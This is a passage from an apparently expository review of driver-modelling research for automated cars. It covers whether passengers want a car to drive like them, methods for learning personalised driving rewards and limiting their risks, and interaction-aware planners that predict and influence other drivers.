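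The test was open-loop, and the learned cost doesn't describe any car owner's driving style. The researchers used Waymo recordings and fitted the cost only to the path of Waymo's own car in each scene, because that car never drove aggressively or unsafely.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested on 15 students the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers on parts of the same route in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own drive. They measured how defensive each style was by averaging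 features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 people preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one of four traffic situations, and on average the preferred style was more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). That p-value is too low, because the test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. When each situation was tested separately, the difference was significant in only two of the four.

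In each situation, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

The result fits an older finding, which Basu and colleagues cite, that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. But the simulator didn't move, so the student passengers felt no braking or cornering. They also had to choose the best of four styles, and the one they wanted may not have been among them.

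Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) used a moving simulator in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*. Their 24 participants, aged 20 to 49, rode along five miles of English country roads in three driving styles. Two were recordings of real drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a neural network trained on ten other drivers. Participants gave ratings from −5 to +5 at 24 points along the road and again at the end, once for comfort and once for naturalness, defined as closeness to one's own driving.

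In the final ratings, people found the defensive recording more comfortable than both other styles (p < 0.001), while the aggressive recording and the network didn't differ significantly. People who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive style more natural. The network, which learned an average from ten people, was thus less comfortable than one calm person's driving, so a general reward may not be a safe default either.

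Age may also affect which style people prefer. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Older people's own driving may reflect what they can still manage more than what they like.

Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 French speakers to imagine trips on different roads, in different weather and traffic, in a car that drives itself but may ask them to take over. For each trip, participants gave the speed they would drive and the speed they would want from the car. They wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. Those who trusted automated cars least wanted a lower speed, while those who trusted them most wanted nearly their own. If trust grows with experience, a car that suits its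 owner in the first month may later seem slow. But the answers are about imagined trips and cover only speed.

Delmas and colleagues also cite several studies in which people did prefer a personalised style and found it more comfortable and trustworthy. The findings may disagree partly because the studies compared personalised styles with different alternatives. In one of those studies, the other styles were artificial. Someone can prefer a replay of their own driving to an artificial style and still prefer a calm human style to their own.

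Other results suggest that basic qualities of the ride matter more than resemblance to the user's own driving. *Designing The Drive* (2025) reports a simulator study in which comfort ratings averaged 4.6 for a standard automated car and 5 for a personalised one, and the study found no difference between them. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more highly automated of two systems, apparently because they didn't have to intervene, although its lane changes were quite unlike their own. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that a pedestrian near the road made no difference to passengers' comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the most severe discomfort when it drove dynamically.

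Recordings of an owner's driving are therefore weak evidence of how the owner wants to be driven, though they are probably better evidence for younger drivers and those who trust the car.

### Learning from comparisons

A car can also ask. It drives past a lorry in two ways on different days, or shows two simulated drives on a screen, and the owner says which is better. The usual model of the answer is the maximum-entropy formula with two candidates:

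$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{V(A)}}{e^{V(A)}+e^{V(B)}}$$

Here $V$ is the score of a drive and $A\succ B$ means that the owner prefers A. If $V$ is a weighted sum of features, an answer in favour of A moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)\,(f_A-f_B)$$

so surprising answers change them most.

Suppose a car has learned from its owner's driving to put a weight of 4 on speed and −1 on closeness. Drive A pulls out early and passes the lorry at a moderate speed, with speed and closeness features of (0.8, 0.2). Drive B stays close until the last moment and passes faster, with features of (1.0, 0.6). The scores are 3.0 for A and 3.4 for B, so the model gives the owner a 40% probability of preferring A. The owner says they prefer A, and a learning step of size 1 changes the weights to 3.88 and −1.24, which raises the probability to 43%. If the owner gives the same answer three more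 times, the weights reach 3.56 and −1.89, and the model puts A slightly ahead. Because these updates use the owner's answers, the car will learn to drive like A even if the owner keeps driving like B.

Learning from comparisons is slow, however, because each answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas a recorded choice among 33 candidate paths can carry up to five. One compromise is to fit a reward to the owner's driving, then correct it with a few questions. The car can also learn from the driver's takeovers. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) cites examples of both approaches for lane keeping.

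*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to let the user adjust how aggressively a car drives. It trains a neural network to imitate people driving in a simulator, and part of the network outputs a single number for how aggressive a manoeuvre is. The training compares pairs of manoeuvres with the formula above, but by which one is more aggressive. The user then sets the number between −1 and 1, and the network drives accordingly. At a low setting, the simulated car waits behind slower traffic, and at a high setting it overtakes.

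To save labour, Liu and colleagues judged the pairs with a rule instead of asking people. The rule used speed, throttle and, within 20 metres of another vehicle, the distance to it and the deviation from the lane line. The slider therefore follows the researchers' definition of aggressiveness. They also acknowledge that the same setting can seem more aggressive in one situation than in another, so drivers may have to keep adjusting it.

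In 20 random simulated scenarios, the network safely completed an average of 92% of the distance, compared with 83% for a similar network without the slider and 51% for plain behaviour cloning. The results varied so much between scenarios that the gap between 92% and 83% could be due to chance, but the advantage over behaviour cloning is too large for that.

A single slider for driving style suits people who can't recognise their own driving, since they only need to notice whether the car is too fast or too cautious. But one number can't represent a preference for both high speeds and long gaps to the car ahead.

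### Fifty drivers in Person2Drive

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Person2Drive, a benchmark for measuring how closely a car copies an individual's driving. Fifty people drove four one-kilometre routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for 55 hours in total. They repeated two routes eight times and the other two twice, which shows how much each person's driving varies.

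The researchers describe a drive with the ten indicators that differ most between people. They then measure the distance between two sets of drives with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The similarity score is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{1}{1+\text{MMD}}$$

so identical styles score 1. Two sets of drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681.

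To personalise a car, the method starts with a network trained on general driving and adjusts only the last part, which outputs the trajectory. A second network, the style reward model, converts a trajectory into the ten indicators, and training brings the car's indicators closer to the owner's. This raised the average similarity between car and owner from 0.665 to 0.680. By this measure, the personalised car resembled its owner about as much as a stranger did. A person scores 0.941 when compared with themselves, so training closed only about 5% of the gap.

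Sorting people into types worked worse than not personalising at all, with networks trained on aggressive, normal or conservative driving scoring only 0.61 to 0.62. In a separate comparison of methods, inverse reinforcement learning scored lowest at 0.659, behind learning from preferences (0.680), behaviour cloning (0.681) and the style reward model (0.706).

Dong and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare the personalised car with the original. On the two test routes, 76% and 72% preferred the personalised car. The adjustment also made the car a better driver, so they may have preferred it for that reason rather than for how well it matched a user's style. Its driving score on the benchmark rose from 58.2 to 70.1 on these routes, while its success rate stayed at about 98%. On Bench2Drive, a harder set of simulated scenarios, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.5%. Personalisation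 did not make driving worse there, but the original network already failed most of the time.

### Instructions and a questionnaire in Drive My Way

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work". It also uses CARLA, with recordings of 30 drivers in 20 scenarios. Each driver filled in a questionnaire on their background, driving experience and habits. One network converts the answers into a list of numbers, another does the same for the driver's behaviour, and training makes the two lists similar for the same person. The car can then adapt to a new user from the questionnaire alone.

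The researchers trained the system on 25 of the drivers and reported detailed results for two of these and for two of the remaining five. They grouped all drivers by their recordings, then checked whether the car's driving fell into the same group as its user's. It did so in 11 of 12 test drives for each of the two drivers from training and in 10 of 12 for each of the two new ones. Ten evaluators rated the resemblance between car and user at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. An earlier method, which learns a trade-off between speed and comfort, scored 3.5 to 6.2. Matching the user's group is a looser standard than Person2Drive's, and the evaluators judged likeness, not whether the users would enjoy the ride. A questionnaire may have one advantage because it records how people see themselves, which in Basu and colleagues' study was close to what they preferred.

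Instructions act through a reward with three terms:

$$R=w_s R_{\text{safety}}+w_e R_{\text{efficiency}}+w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term falls as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. For each instruction, a large language model proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed within fixed bounds, and experts review them. An aggressive instruction gets a higher weight on efficiency and a lower time-to-collision threshold. The researchers use this reward to train the car in advance.

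Wang and colleagues compared this with a version whose three weights stay the same for every instruction. They ended each run at the first collision:

| Weights | Instruction | Successful runs | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aggressive | 71.0% | 7.86 | 5.29 |
| Fixed | Conservative | 71.1% | 7.75 | 5.37 |
| Adapted | Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.72 | 6.01 |
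| Adapted | Conservative | 71.6% | 6.18 | 5.26 |

With fixed weights, the car drove almost the same way whatever the instruction. With adapted weights, the styles became clearly different, and the aggressive car failed more often. It accelerated harder than the fixed version but was no faster. The effect can be larger for an individual driver. In emergency-braking scenarios, one driver's instruction to be aggressive cut the driving score from 95.1 to 84.0.

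The car can trade safety against the other two terms in this reward. With equal weights on safety and efficiency, going under the time-to-collision threshold lowers the reward by as much as moving from a very unwelcome speed to exactly the preferred one raises it. If efficiency has the larger weight, the car can get a higher reward by accepting a short time to collision.

### Limits on a risky driver's reward

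IRL reproduces whatever the demonstrator does. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, one of them deliberately hit other cars, and the fitted reward gave collisions a positive weight. Few owners drive like that, but many follow too closely, and a reward that fits them well will make the car do the same.

The simplest protection is to choose which demonstrations the car learns from. Huang, Liu and colleagues used only driving by Waymo's cautious car, and Kim and colleagues leave out any recording that breaks predefined safety limits. This has little effect for a careful owner, but it removes much of what makes a habitual tailgater's driving distinctive, and perhaps most of the data.

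**A fixed collision penalty.** The engineer sets the weight on collisions instead of fitting it. The Hollywood Freeway study set it to −10. Recorded drivers almost never crash, so a large penalty hardly affects how closely the planner matches them if it knows what other vehicles will do, but the size of the penalty matters when forecasts are uncertain. At −10, a 1% probability of a crash lowers a manoeuvre's reward by 0.1 points. The hurried driver from the first example has a weight of 4 on speed, so a planner with this reward would accept that risk to gain a little more than 0.025 on the speed scale, which is 3 km/h if the scale runs up to 120 km/h.

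With a collision penalty of −10,000, even the largest possible gain in speed would justify at most a 0.04% chance of a crash. But forecasts often include an unlikely future in which another car swerves, so this planner may hesitate at gaps that its owner would readily take. A collision penalty also ignores near misses, so a car that follows another by half a second is not penalized unless it crashes.

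**Hard constraints.** The planner can discard every candidate that breaks a rule and use the reward to choose among the rest, as the one on the Las Vegas Strip did. The car then departs from its user's style only when the user wants to go beyond the limit. Suppose the rule is a time gap of at least 1.2 seconds. An owner who prefers two seconds still gets two, but anyone who prefers less than 1.2 gets 1.2. At 30 m/s, an owner who prefers 0.8 seconds would follow at 36 metres instead of 24. Huang, Liu and colleagues' planner contains such a rule. Its fastest candidate ends at the speed limit, so it can't reproduce a driver who habitually speeds.

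Constraints can also rule out every candidate. If another car cuts in 0.6 seconds ahead, every candidate breaks the 1.2-second rule at first, so the planner needs a fallback, such as braking gently until the gap is restored.

**Bounds on the weights.** An engineer who wants to limit the risks a car takes has to bound the amount of speed that compensates for a given amount of risk, because only the ratios of the weights affect the car's behaviour. A bound on the risk weight alone can fail. For example, if that weight must be −2 or lower, weights of 4 on speed and −0.5 on risk break the rule, but multiplying both by 10 satisfies it without changing the risks the car takes.

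Bounds can also expose a bad feature. In the highD test, the collision weight shrank because the collision feature scored safe lane changes as dangerous. A bound would have kept the weight large, and the model would have assigned a low probability to the recorded lane changes. The cars would have crashed less, but they would also have driven less like the recorded drivers.

### What safety cost in a lane-keeping test

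Kim and colleagues measured the loss of likeness directly, in a simpler task. Their controller only steers, and it works by aiming at a point on the desired path some distance ahead:

$$\delta=\arctan\left(\frac{2L\sin\alpha}{l_d}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheels, $L$ is the distance between the axles, $l_d$ is the look-ahead distance and $\alpha$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the point. The desired path is offset from the middle of the lane by $a+b\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the road. The offset and the look-ahead distance describe the driver, and the look-ahead distance changes with speed. Inferring this description from recordings is similar to inferring a reward.

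Two people each drove 16 left-hand bends in a simulator at 30 to 70 km/h. The method inferred that driver 1 cut 34 centimetres towards the inside of the tightest bend and driver 2 about 26. At 70 km/h, driver 1's look-ahead distance was 21 metres and driver 2's was 10, so driver 2 corrected more promptly. The two drivers' 95% intervals for look-ahead distance didn't overlap at any speed.

The method is Bayesian, so it gives a probability to every combination of settings that might explain the recordings. To make it safer, Kim and colleagues multiply this probability by a factor for each bend on which the simulated car comes within 25 centimetres of the edge of the lane. For a clearance of $c$ metres, the factor is

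$$e^{-225\left(\frac{0.25-c}{0.25}\right)^2}$$

A clearance of 24 centimetres reduces a setting's probability by about 30%, and a clearance of 22 centimetres reduces it by 96%. The controller then uses the average of the remaining settings, weighted by probability.

Without the penalty, the controller came within 22 centimetres of the edge on two bends. Adding it increased those clearances to 27 and 28 centimetres and changed the average sideways error against the driver's recordings by less than one centimetre on every bend. The penalty mainly ruled out the longest look-ahead distances at high speed, which make the car turn in too early. The recordings were consistent with a range of look-ahead distances, so a safer value could still fit the driver.

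Adding the same penalty to an ordinary best fit helped less, because the best fit uses only one combination of settings and the penalty stops acting once that combination reaches 25 centimetres. On one bend the best fit already had 27 centimetres and hardly changed, although 17% of the other plausible combinations came too close. The Bayesian version included those combinations and added three centimetres.

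The researchers then connected the controller to a real motorised steering wheel, while a computer simulated the car and the road. On three bends not used to fit the controller, the personalised version matched each driver's recordings more closely than a standard controller did, with average errors of 0.10 to 0.18 metres compared with 0.14 to 0.21 metres. With the personalised controller, the car stayed at least 45 centimetres from the edge, even though the wheel responded about 0.13 seconds late.

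Adding the safety penalty in this test changed the match to each driver's style only a little because of what the demonstrations contained. The two drivers stayed within the safety limits, there was no other traffic, and the penalty only had to choose among settings that fitted the recordings about equally well. If an owner consistently drives ten centimetres from the edge, no safe setting will fit the recordings that well, and a safe controller will drive differently from its owner.

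If Basu and colleagues are right that people want to be driven more defensively than they drive, a driver who keeps a 0.8-second gap to the car ahead may be content with 1.2 seconds as a passenger. A safety limit would then make the car drive less like its owner but closer to how the owner wants to be driven. The tests of the 2026 systems didn't examine this. They used simulated roads and mostly measured how closely the car's driving resembled the driver's. Kim and colleagues leave the question of whether drivers accept the controller to future work.

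## Can a car use the models to predict and influence other drivers?

An automated car in the right-hand lane is planning to move left, and a human driver is slightly behind it in the left lane. Planners traditionally treat the driver as a moving obstacle, predicting the driver's path and keeping the car out of it. In dense traffic, the car may therefore wait a long time for a gap that a person would have created by starting to pull out. An interaction-aware controller is a planner that also accounts for how the driver will respond to the car's own movements. This requires a model of the driver, which a fitted reward function can provide.

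### Planning around the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a controller that solves one optimisation inside another. The inner one finds the driver's best response to a given plan of the car, and the outer one finds the plan whose response suits the car best:

$$u_H^*(u_C)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_C,u_H)$$

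$$u_C^*=\arg\max_{u_C} R_C\big(u_C,\,u_H^*(u_C)\big)$$

Here $u_C$ is the car's plan, a sequence of steering and acceleration values, and $u_H$ is the driver's. $R_C$ and $R_H$ are their rewards, which also depend on the starting positions and speeds. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights fitted to simulator recordings using the local approximation.

With invented rewards and two options each, the merge looks like this:

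| | Driver slows down | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges ahead** | car 4, driver −1 | car −20, driver −20 |
| **Car waits and merges behind** | car 0, driver 1 | car 1, driver 3 |

If the car merges ahead, the driver's best response is to slow down, and the car gets a reward of 4. If it waits, the driver keeps going, and the car gets 1, so the controller merges. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that the driver will keep the same speed in both cases. It therefore expects −20 for merging and 1 for waiting, and it waits. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate their method with the same contrast.

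Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives three reasons not to treat the merge as a full game, in which the driver also tries to influence the car. Solving such games takes too much computation, people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and a game can have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them. The table has two equilibria. Either the car goes first and the driver slows, or the car waits and the driver keeps going, and in both cases neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The controller avoids the problem by making the car the leader and the driver the follower.

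Real plans can vary continuously, so the computer improves the car's plan in small steps. For each step it has to know how the driver's best response would change. Suppose a driver wants to go at 33 m/s but also dislikes differing in speed from the car that has merged ahead at speed $c$:

$$R_H=-(v-33)^2-\tfrac12(v-c)^2$$

At the driver's best speed $v^*$, the slope of this reward is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $c$ gives

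$$\frac{dv^*}{dc}=-\frac{\partial^2R_H/\partial v\,\partial c}{\partial^2R_H/\partial v^2}=-\frac{1}{-3}=\frac13$$

So if the car drives 3 m/s slower, the driver slows by 1 m/s. The controller uses the matrix version of this formula for all the values in the plan. It carries out only the first step of the plan, then plans again.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the controller with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. She compared a car rewarded only for its own speed and safety with one also rewarded for having a particular effect on the driver.

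| Effect in the car's reward | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly (p < 0.0001) |
| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Moved towards the free lane (p < 0.001 or lower) |
| Driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often (p < 0.0001) |

The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without an engineer programming them. The drivers moved in the intended direction, but not exactly as predicted.

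This is good evidence that a car can influence people, but weak evidence that the fitted reward describes them. Almost anyone brakes when a car pulls in close ahead, and IDM would predict that too. Running the same planner with IDM as the driver model would have shown what the learned reward adds. Each scene also contained only one human driver, which Sadigh considers a bigger limitation than the simple simulator. It is not clear how to formulate the problem with several drivers who also react to one another.

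The car in the table gets ahead by making someone else brake, because its reward counts only its own interests. One remedy is the courtesy term described earlier, and another is to add the other driver's reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the car's own. In the table, merging ahead is then worth $4-\lambda$ and waiting $1+3\lambda$, so the car waits if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, call their version of this weight a selfishness factor. They tried six values with 21 people in a simulated two-lane merge and found that a suitable value shortened the merge for both vehicles.

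### Testing the driver's reaction

The first controller used the same weights for every driver. Sadigh points out that some drivers never brake to let anyone in while others gladly make room, and that the same driver can be attentive one minute and distracted the next. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues therefore have the car estimate the driver's type during the encounter. The car assigns a probability to each of a few possible reward functions and updates them after each of the driver's reactions.

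The car can also act in order to learn. Sadigh and colleagues give it the reward

$$r=\mathcal H(b_t)-\mathcal H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $b_t$ is the car's current set of probabilities, $\mathcal H$ is its entropy, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the reward for making progress. The first two terms reward the car for becoming more certain.

Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it just drives alongside, both types of driver keep their speed and the car learns nothing. If it edges towards the lane line, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The car then raises the probability of attentiveness to 82% if the driver brakes, and lowers it to 11% otherwise. The remaining uncertainty averages about 0.6 bits, so edging over gives the car about 0.4 bits of information.

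In user studies, a car that moved closer to other drivers to test their reactions identified each driver's type significantly more accurately than it could by passive observation, and it also drove more efficiently. But the car has to move closer before it knows whether the driver is paying attention. It learns the most when the driver doesn't react, which is also when it is in the most danger, so the planner needs to leave enough room to withdraw.

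### Social value orientation

Instead of choosing from a few driver types, a car can place each driver on a scale. Social psychologists measure how people divide benefits between themselves and others, and call the result social value orientation. It is an angle $\alpha$, and in a driver model it combines two rewards:

$$R_\alpha=R_{\text{own}}\cos\alpha+R_{\text{others}}\sin\alpha$$

At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. Just below 360°, the sine, which weights the others' reward, is negative, so the driver gains from making others worse off.

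Suppose a driver loses 2 points by opening a gap for a merging car, which gains 3. The driver's total changes by $-2\cos\alpha+3\sin\alpha$, which is positive if the angle is above about 34°. A car can therefore use the driver's decisions to estimate the angle. Under the maximum-entropy formula, a driver at 0° has a 12% probability of opening the gap, and a driver at 45° has a 67% probability. If a car considers these two angles equally likely and then sees the driver open a gap, the probability of 45° rises to 85%. If the driver opens a second gap, it rises to 97%.

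In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues built this idea into a car's planner. Wen, Jian and He (2023) write in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* that the car observes nearby drivers, estimates their angles by inverse reinforcement learning and works out its own actions in real time. They report that including the angle improved the predictions.

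*SocialTraj* shows more clearly where such a gain comes from. It watches a vehicle for three seconds and updates a probability distribution over its driver's angle with each new stretch of movement. The estimate goes into a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. The network also receives the planned path of the automated car and predicts the next five seconds. The researchers tested it on NGSIM and highD. The table gives the average error in metres of the best of several predictions:

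| Version | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no planned path | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Angle fixed at 0° | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Angle fixed at 45° | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Angle fixed at 90° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Estimated angle, no planned path | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Estimated angle and planned path | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Estimating each driver's angle lowers the error by 3 to 4 centimetres compared with assuming 45° for everyone. Using the automated car's planned path lowers it by about as much. The recordings contain no automated car and no plans, so the "planned path" is presumably the one a human driver went on to take. That path may already reflect how the other vehicle behaved, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they would be on the road.

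The full method also beat six other neural networks, the best of which had an average error of 0.35 metres on NGSIM and 0.31 on highD. The researchers report that their method needs 40% fewer steps than a plain diffusion model. With the shorter process, though, its error on NGSIM was 0.37 metres, higher than with any fixed angle.

The angle may not measure generosity. In one merge from the Interstate 80 recordings, a driver at about 16 m/s moved into a lane where another car was doing about 7 m/s. The slower car stayed slow, and its driver's estimated angle rose to about 135°, which the researchers interpret as strong altruism. But the cosine is negative at 135°, so the formula describes someone who prefers to be worse off. A driver stuck in a slow lane would behave the same way without intending to help anybody. The angle can improve predictions even if it reflects the effects of traffic,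 but a car that treated it as a measure of kindness might predict that the driver will give way again when the lane speeds up.

### Too bold or too timid

The controller of Sadigh and colleagues assumes that the other driver correctly predicts the car's planned movements. In her dissertation, Sadigh argues that people can extrapolate well enough over a short time, but accepts that the model would fail if the other driver were an adversary.

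In the merging table, the assumption matters most when the car pulls out ahead. Letting the driver choose with some randomness hardly helps. Slowing down scores 19 points more than keeping speed, so under the maximum-entropy formula the odds that the driver slows are $e^{19}$, or about 180 million to one. The formula allows for a driver who makes a slightly worse choice, but not for one who is looking at a phone and makes no choice.

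Let $q$ be the real probability that the driver doesn't slow down. The car's expected reward for merging ahead is then $4(1-q)-20q$, which exceeds the reward of 1 for waiting if $q$ is below 12.5%. If the collision penalty is 1,000 instead of 20, $q$ has to be below 0.3%. A car that wrongly assumes $q$ is zero will pull out in front of distracted drivers. With the larger penalty, a car that estimates $q$ at 1% will refuse gaps that nearly every driver would have opened, and may never get into the lane in heavy traffic. Siebinga considers many current automated cars too conservative and sometimes awkward, which could make people less willing to accept them and could also affect safety.

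The driver may also think they are the leader. Both equilibria in the table are reasonable, but if the car acts on the first and the driver on the second, they collide. Two automated cars with this controller could also collide if each treated the other as the follower.

A poor reward function adds to the danger. When Siebinga and colleagues fitted a reward rebuilt from such a controller to highD, more than a quarter of the simulated drivers crashed. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars that influence other drivers as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, but the evidence comes from user studies in simulation.

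*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) relaxes two of the assumptions. Its planner solves a strategic game in which the car and driver influence each other, and uses the result to guide a detailed short-range planner. The car can therefore account for benefits beyond the short plan, such as a clear road after the merge. The method also allows for drivers who do not respond perfectly rationally.

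### How people drive behind a Waymo car

The weights in these controllers come from people driving among other people, so they may not describe how people drive near an automated car.

Wen and colleagues looked for such a difference in Waymo's public recordings. They compared 264 drivers who followed a Waymo car for at least 15 seconds on a straight stretch of road with 1,376 who followed a human-driven vehicle. They sorted each set into an aggressive and a non-aggressive group, leaving out some drivers who matched neither, and fitted a neural-network reward to each group.

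According to these rewards, non-aggressive drivers travelling at 12 to 16 m/s preferred to stay 22 to 28 metres behind a Waymo car, but only 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven one. Aggressive drivers behind a Waymo car preferred to drive 2 to 2.5 m/s slower than it. When Wen and colleagues fitted IDM to each driver instead, the desired time gap and the maximum acceleration differed significantly between the two settings in both groups.

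The sorting may have produced part of this difference. Wen and colleagues sorted the two sets separately, and 56% of the drivers behind Waymo's cars ended up in the aggressive group, compared with 29% of those behind people. Moving middling drivers from the non-aggressive group to the aggressive one raises the average gap in both groups, even if nobody drives differently. The group averages they publish suggest that this happened:

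| Average time gap (seconds) | Behind a Waymo car | Behind a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive group | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Aggressive group | 2.24 | 1.98 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 2.48 |

The last row averages the two groups, weighted by size, and shows practically no difference. Drivers may still respond to an automated car in ways that an average time gap doesn't show, for instance by varying their speed less. Wen and colleagues' reward model predicted the distance to a Waymo car with errors 18% to 25% lower than IDM's, but each test set contained only about 20 drivers.

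If there is an effect, its cause is also unclear. People may distrust a car covered in sensors, or they may be reacting to its smoother driving. Wen and colleagues note that people might react differently to another company's car, and that merging and lane changes need their own study. An interaction-aware controller would most need to know how people react to it during those manoeuvres.

### Two drivers who respond to each other

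Siebinga objects to the leader-and-follower scheme itself. He calls its central idea the one-way interaction assumption, because the modelled driver responds to everyone else but nobody responds back. Game theory includes responses on both sides, but he argues that it was originally meant to describe single decisions by rational players who don't communicate. Drivers, however, negotiate over several seconds and signal their intentions by the way they move.

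In his merging model, a driver judges the risk by comparing their own definite plan with an uncertain belief about what the other driver will do, based on the other vehicle's movements. Once the risk exceeds the driver's limit, they accept the first new plan that is good enough.

When two drivers are due to reach a merging point at the same moment, the risk rises for both as they approach. The driver with the lower risk limit reaches that limit first and brakes. The other sees the car slow down and expects it to arrive later, so their own perceived risk falls and they carry on. This settles who goes first without either driver computing a best response. If their limits are equal, both drivers brake at once, and each then has to interpret the other's braking.

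In the experiment behind the model, which driver merged first depended mostly on the vehicles' initial positions and speeds, and little on differences between the drivers. Siebinga therefore made the risk limits depend on the situation, so that a driver who is behind is more inclined to act than the one in front. If the same holds on real motorways, which are much more complex than the experiment, a car could often predict the outcome of a merge without estimating each driver's social value orientation.

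The active inference model offers another account of how two drivers resolve a conflict. In the two-driver version by Schumann and colleagues, each driver tries to reduce their uncertainty about the other by watching how the other vehicle reacts, relying on rules such as stop signs and priority, and using explicit signals. In a simulated intersection, rules and signals made the drivers more likely to resolve the conflict. But when one driver broke a rule or gave a misleading signal, and the other relied on that rule or signal, they could collide.

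An automated car that influences people therefore has a responsibility not to mislead them. The car that backs up at an intersection in effect signals the other driver to go, even though its designers never modelled communication. If it then moves forward because its next plan scores better, it has misled a driver who may already have started moving. A best-response model would miss this danger because it assumes that the driver knows the car's real plan.

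### Learning from several possible futures

Some recent systems do not fit a reward function to the surrounding drivers. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to allow for different actions nearby drivers might take. News reports in September 2026 described it as a car that considers several human reactions before it acts.

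IDM first calculates a single forecast for the vehicle ahead in each lane. A neural network trained on 2,325 vehicles from highD then adds random variation, so that the same situation can lead to different futures, as it does with real drivers. A second network estimates how likely a human would be to change lane, and MOBIL provides another estimate. The car's policy receives these forecasts and estimates and learns by trial and error, deciding every 2 seconds whether to change lane and every 0.1 seconds how hard to accelerate. The researchers wrote the policy's reward function themselves. It rewards speed, subtracts 1 for a lane change and 100 for a collision, and penalises harsh acceleration.

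The car crashed far less often than two similar systems that lacked these forecasts:

| Share of runs with a collision | Normal traffic | 50% denser traffic | Vehicle ahead brakes to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' car | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar system with MOBIL's rules | 2.7% | 1.8% | 24.1% |
| Similar system without rules | 1.4% | 1.8% | 24.8% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the forecasts. In normal traffic, the same learning method crashed in 3.4% of runs without either addition and in 2.6% with the lane-change estimates. Adding the forecasts of the vehicles ahead cut this to 0.1%.

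The test was easier than real traffic, however, because IDM and MOBIL also controlled the "human" vehicles. The car's forecasts started from the same formula that moved the traffic around it, so they were probably much more accurate than they would be among people. When IDM and MOBIL drove the car, it had no collisions in normal traffic, but it also had the lowest average speed. Fang and colleagues' car averaged 159 km/h, while the cars in highD mostly travel at around 120 km/h.

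The forecasts also cover only the vehicles ahead, so the car has no forecast of whether a driver behind in the next lane will brake for it when it merges. It can learn through practice how such drivers respond, but the simulated drivers it practises with follow MOBIL and IDM, so they always notice a car pulling out in front of them.

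## Can a driver model set the standard for a car's safety?

When another driver pulls out in front of an automated car and the two collide, investigators will want to know whether a competent person would have avoided the crash. Engineers can estimate this with a reference driver, a driver model that serves as the standard for the car's response. They reconstruct the conflict in a simulator, run it once with the car's software driving and once with the model driving, and compare the outcomes. The speed, position and traffic are the same at the start of both runs. If the model avoids the crash and the software doesn't, the car falls short of the standard.

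A reference driver has to respond as well as a competent driver would, and its builders have to decide how well a competent driver responds. It doesn't need to resemble any particular person or have a reward function.

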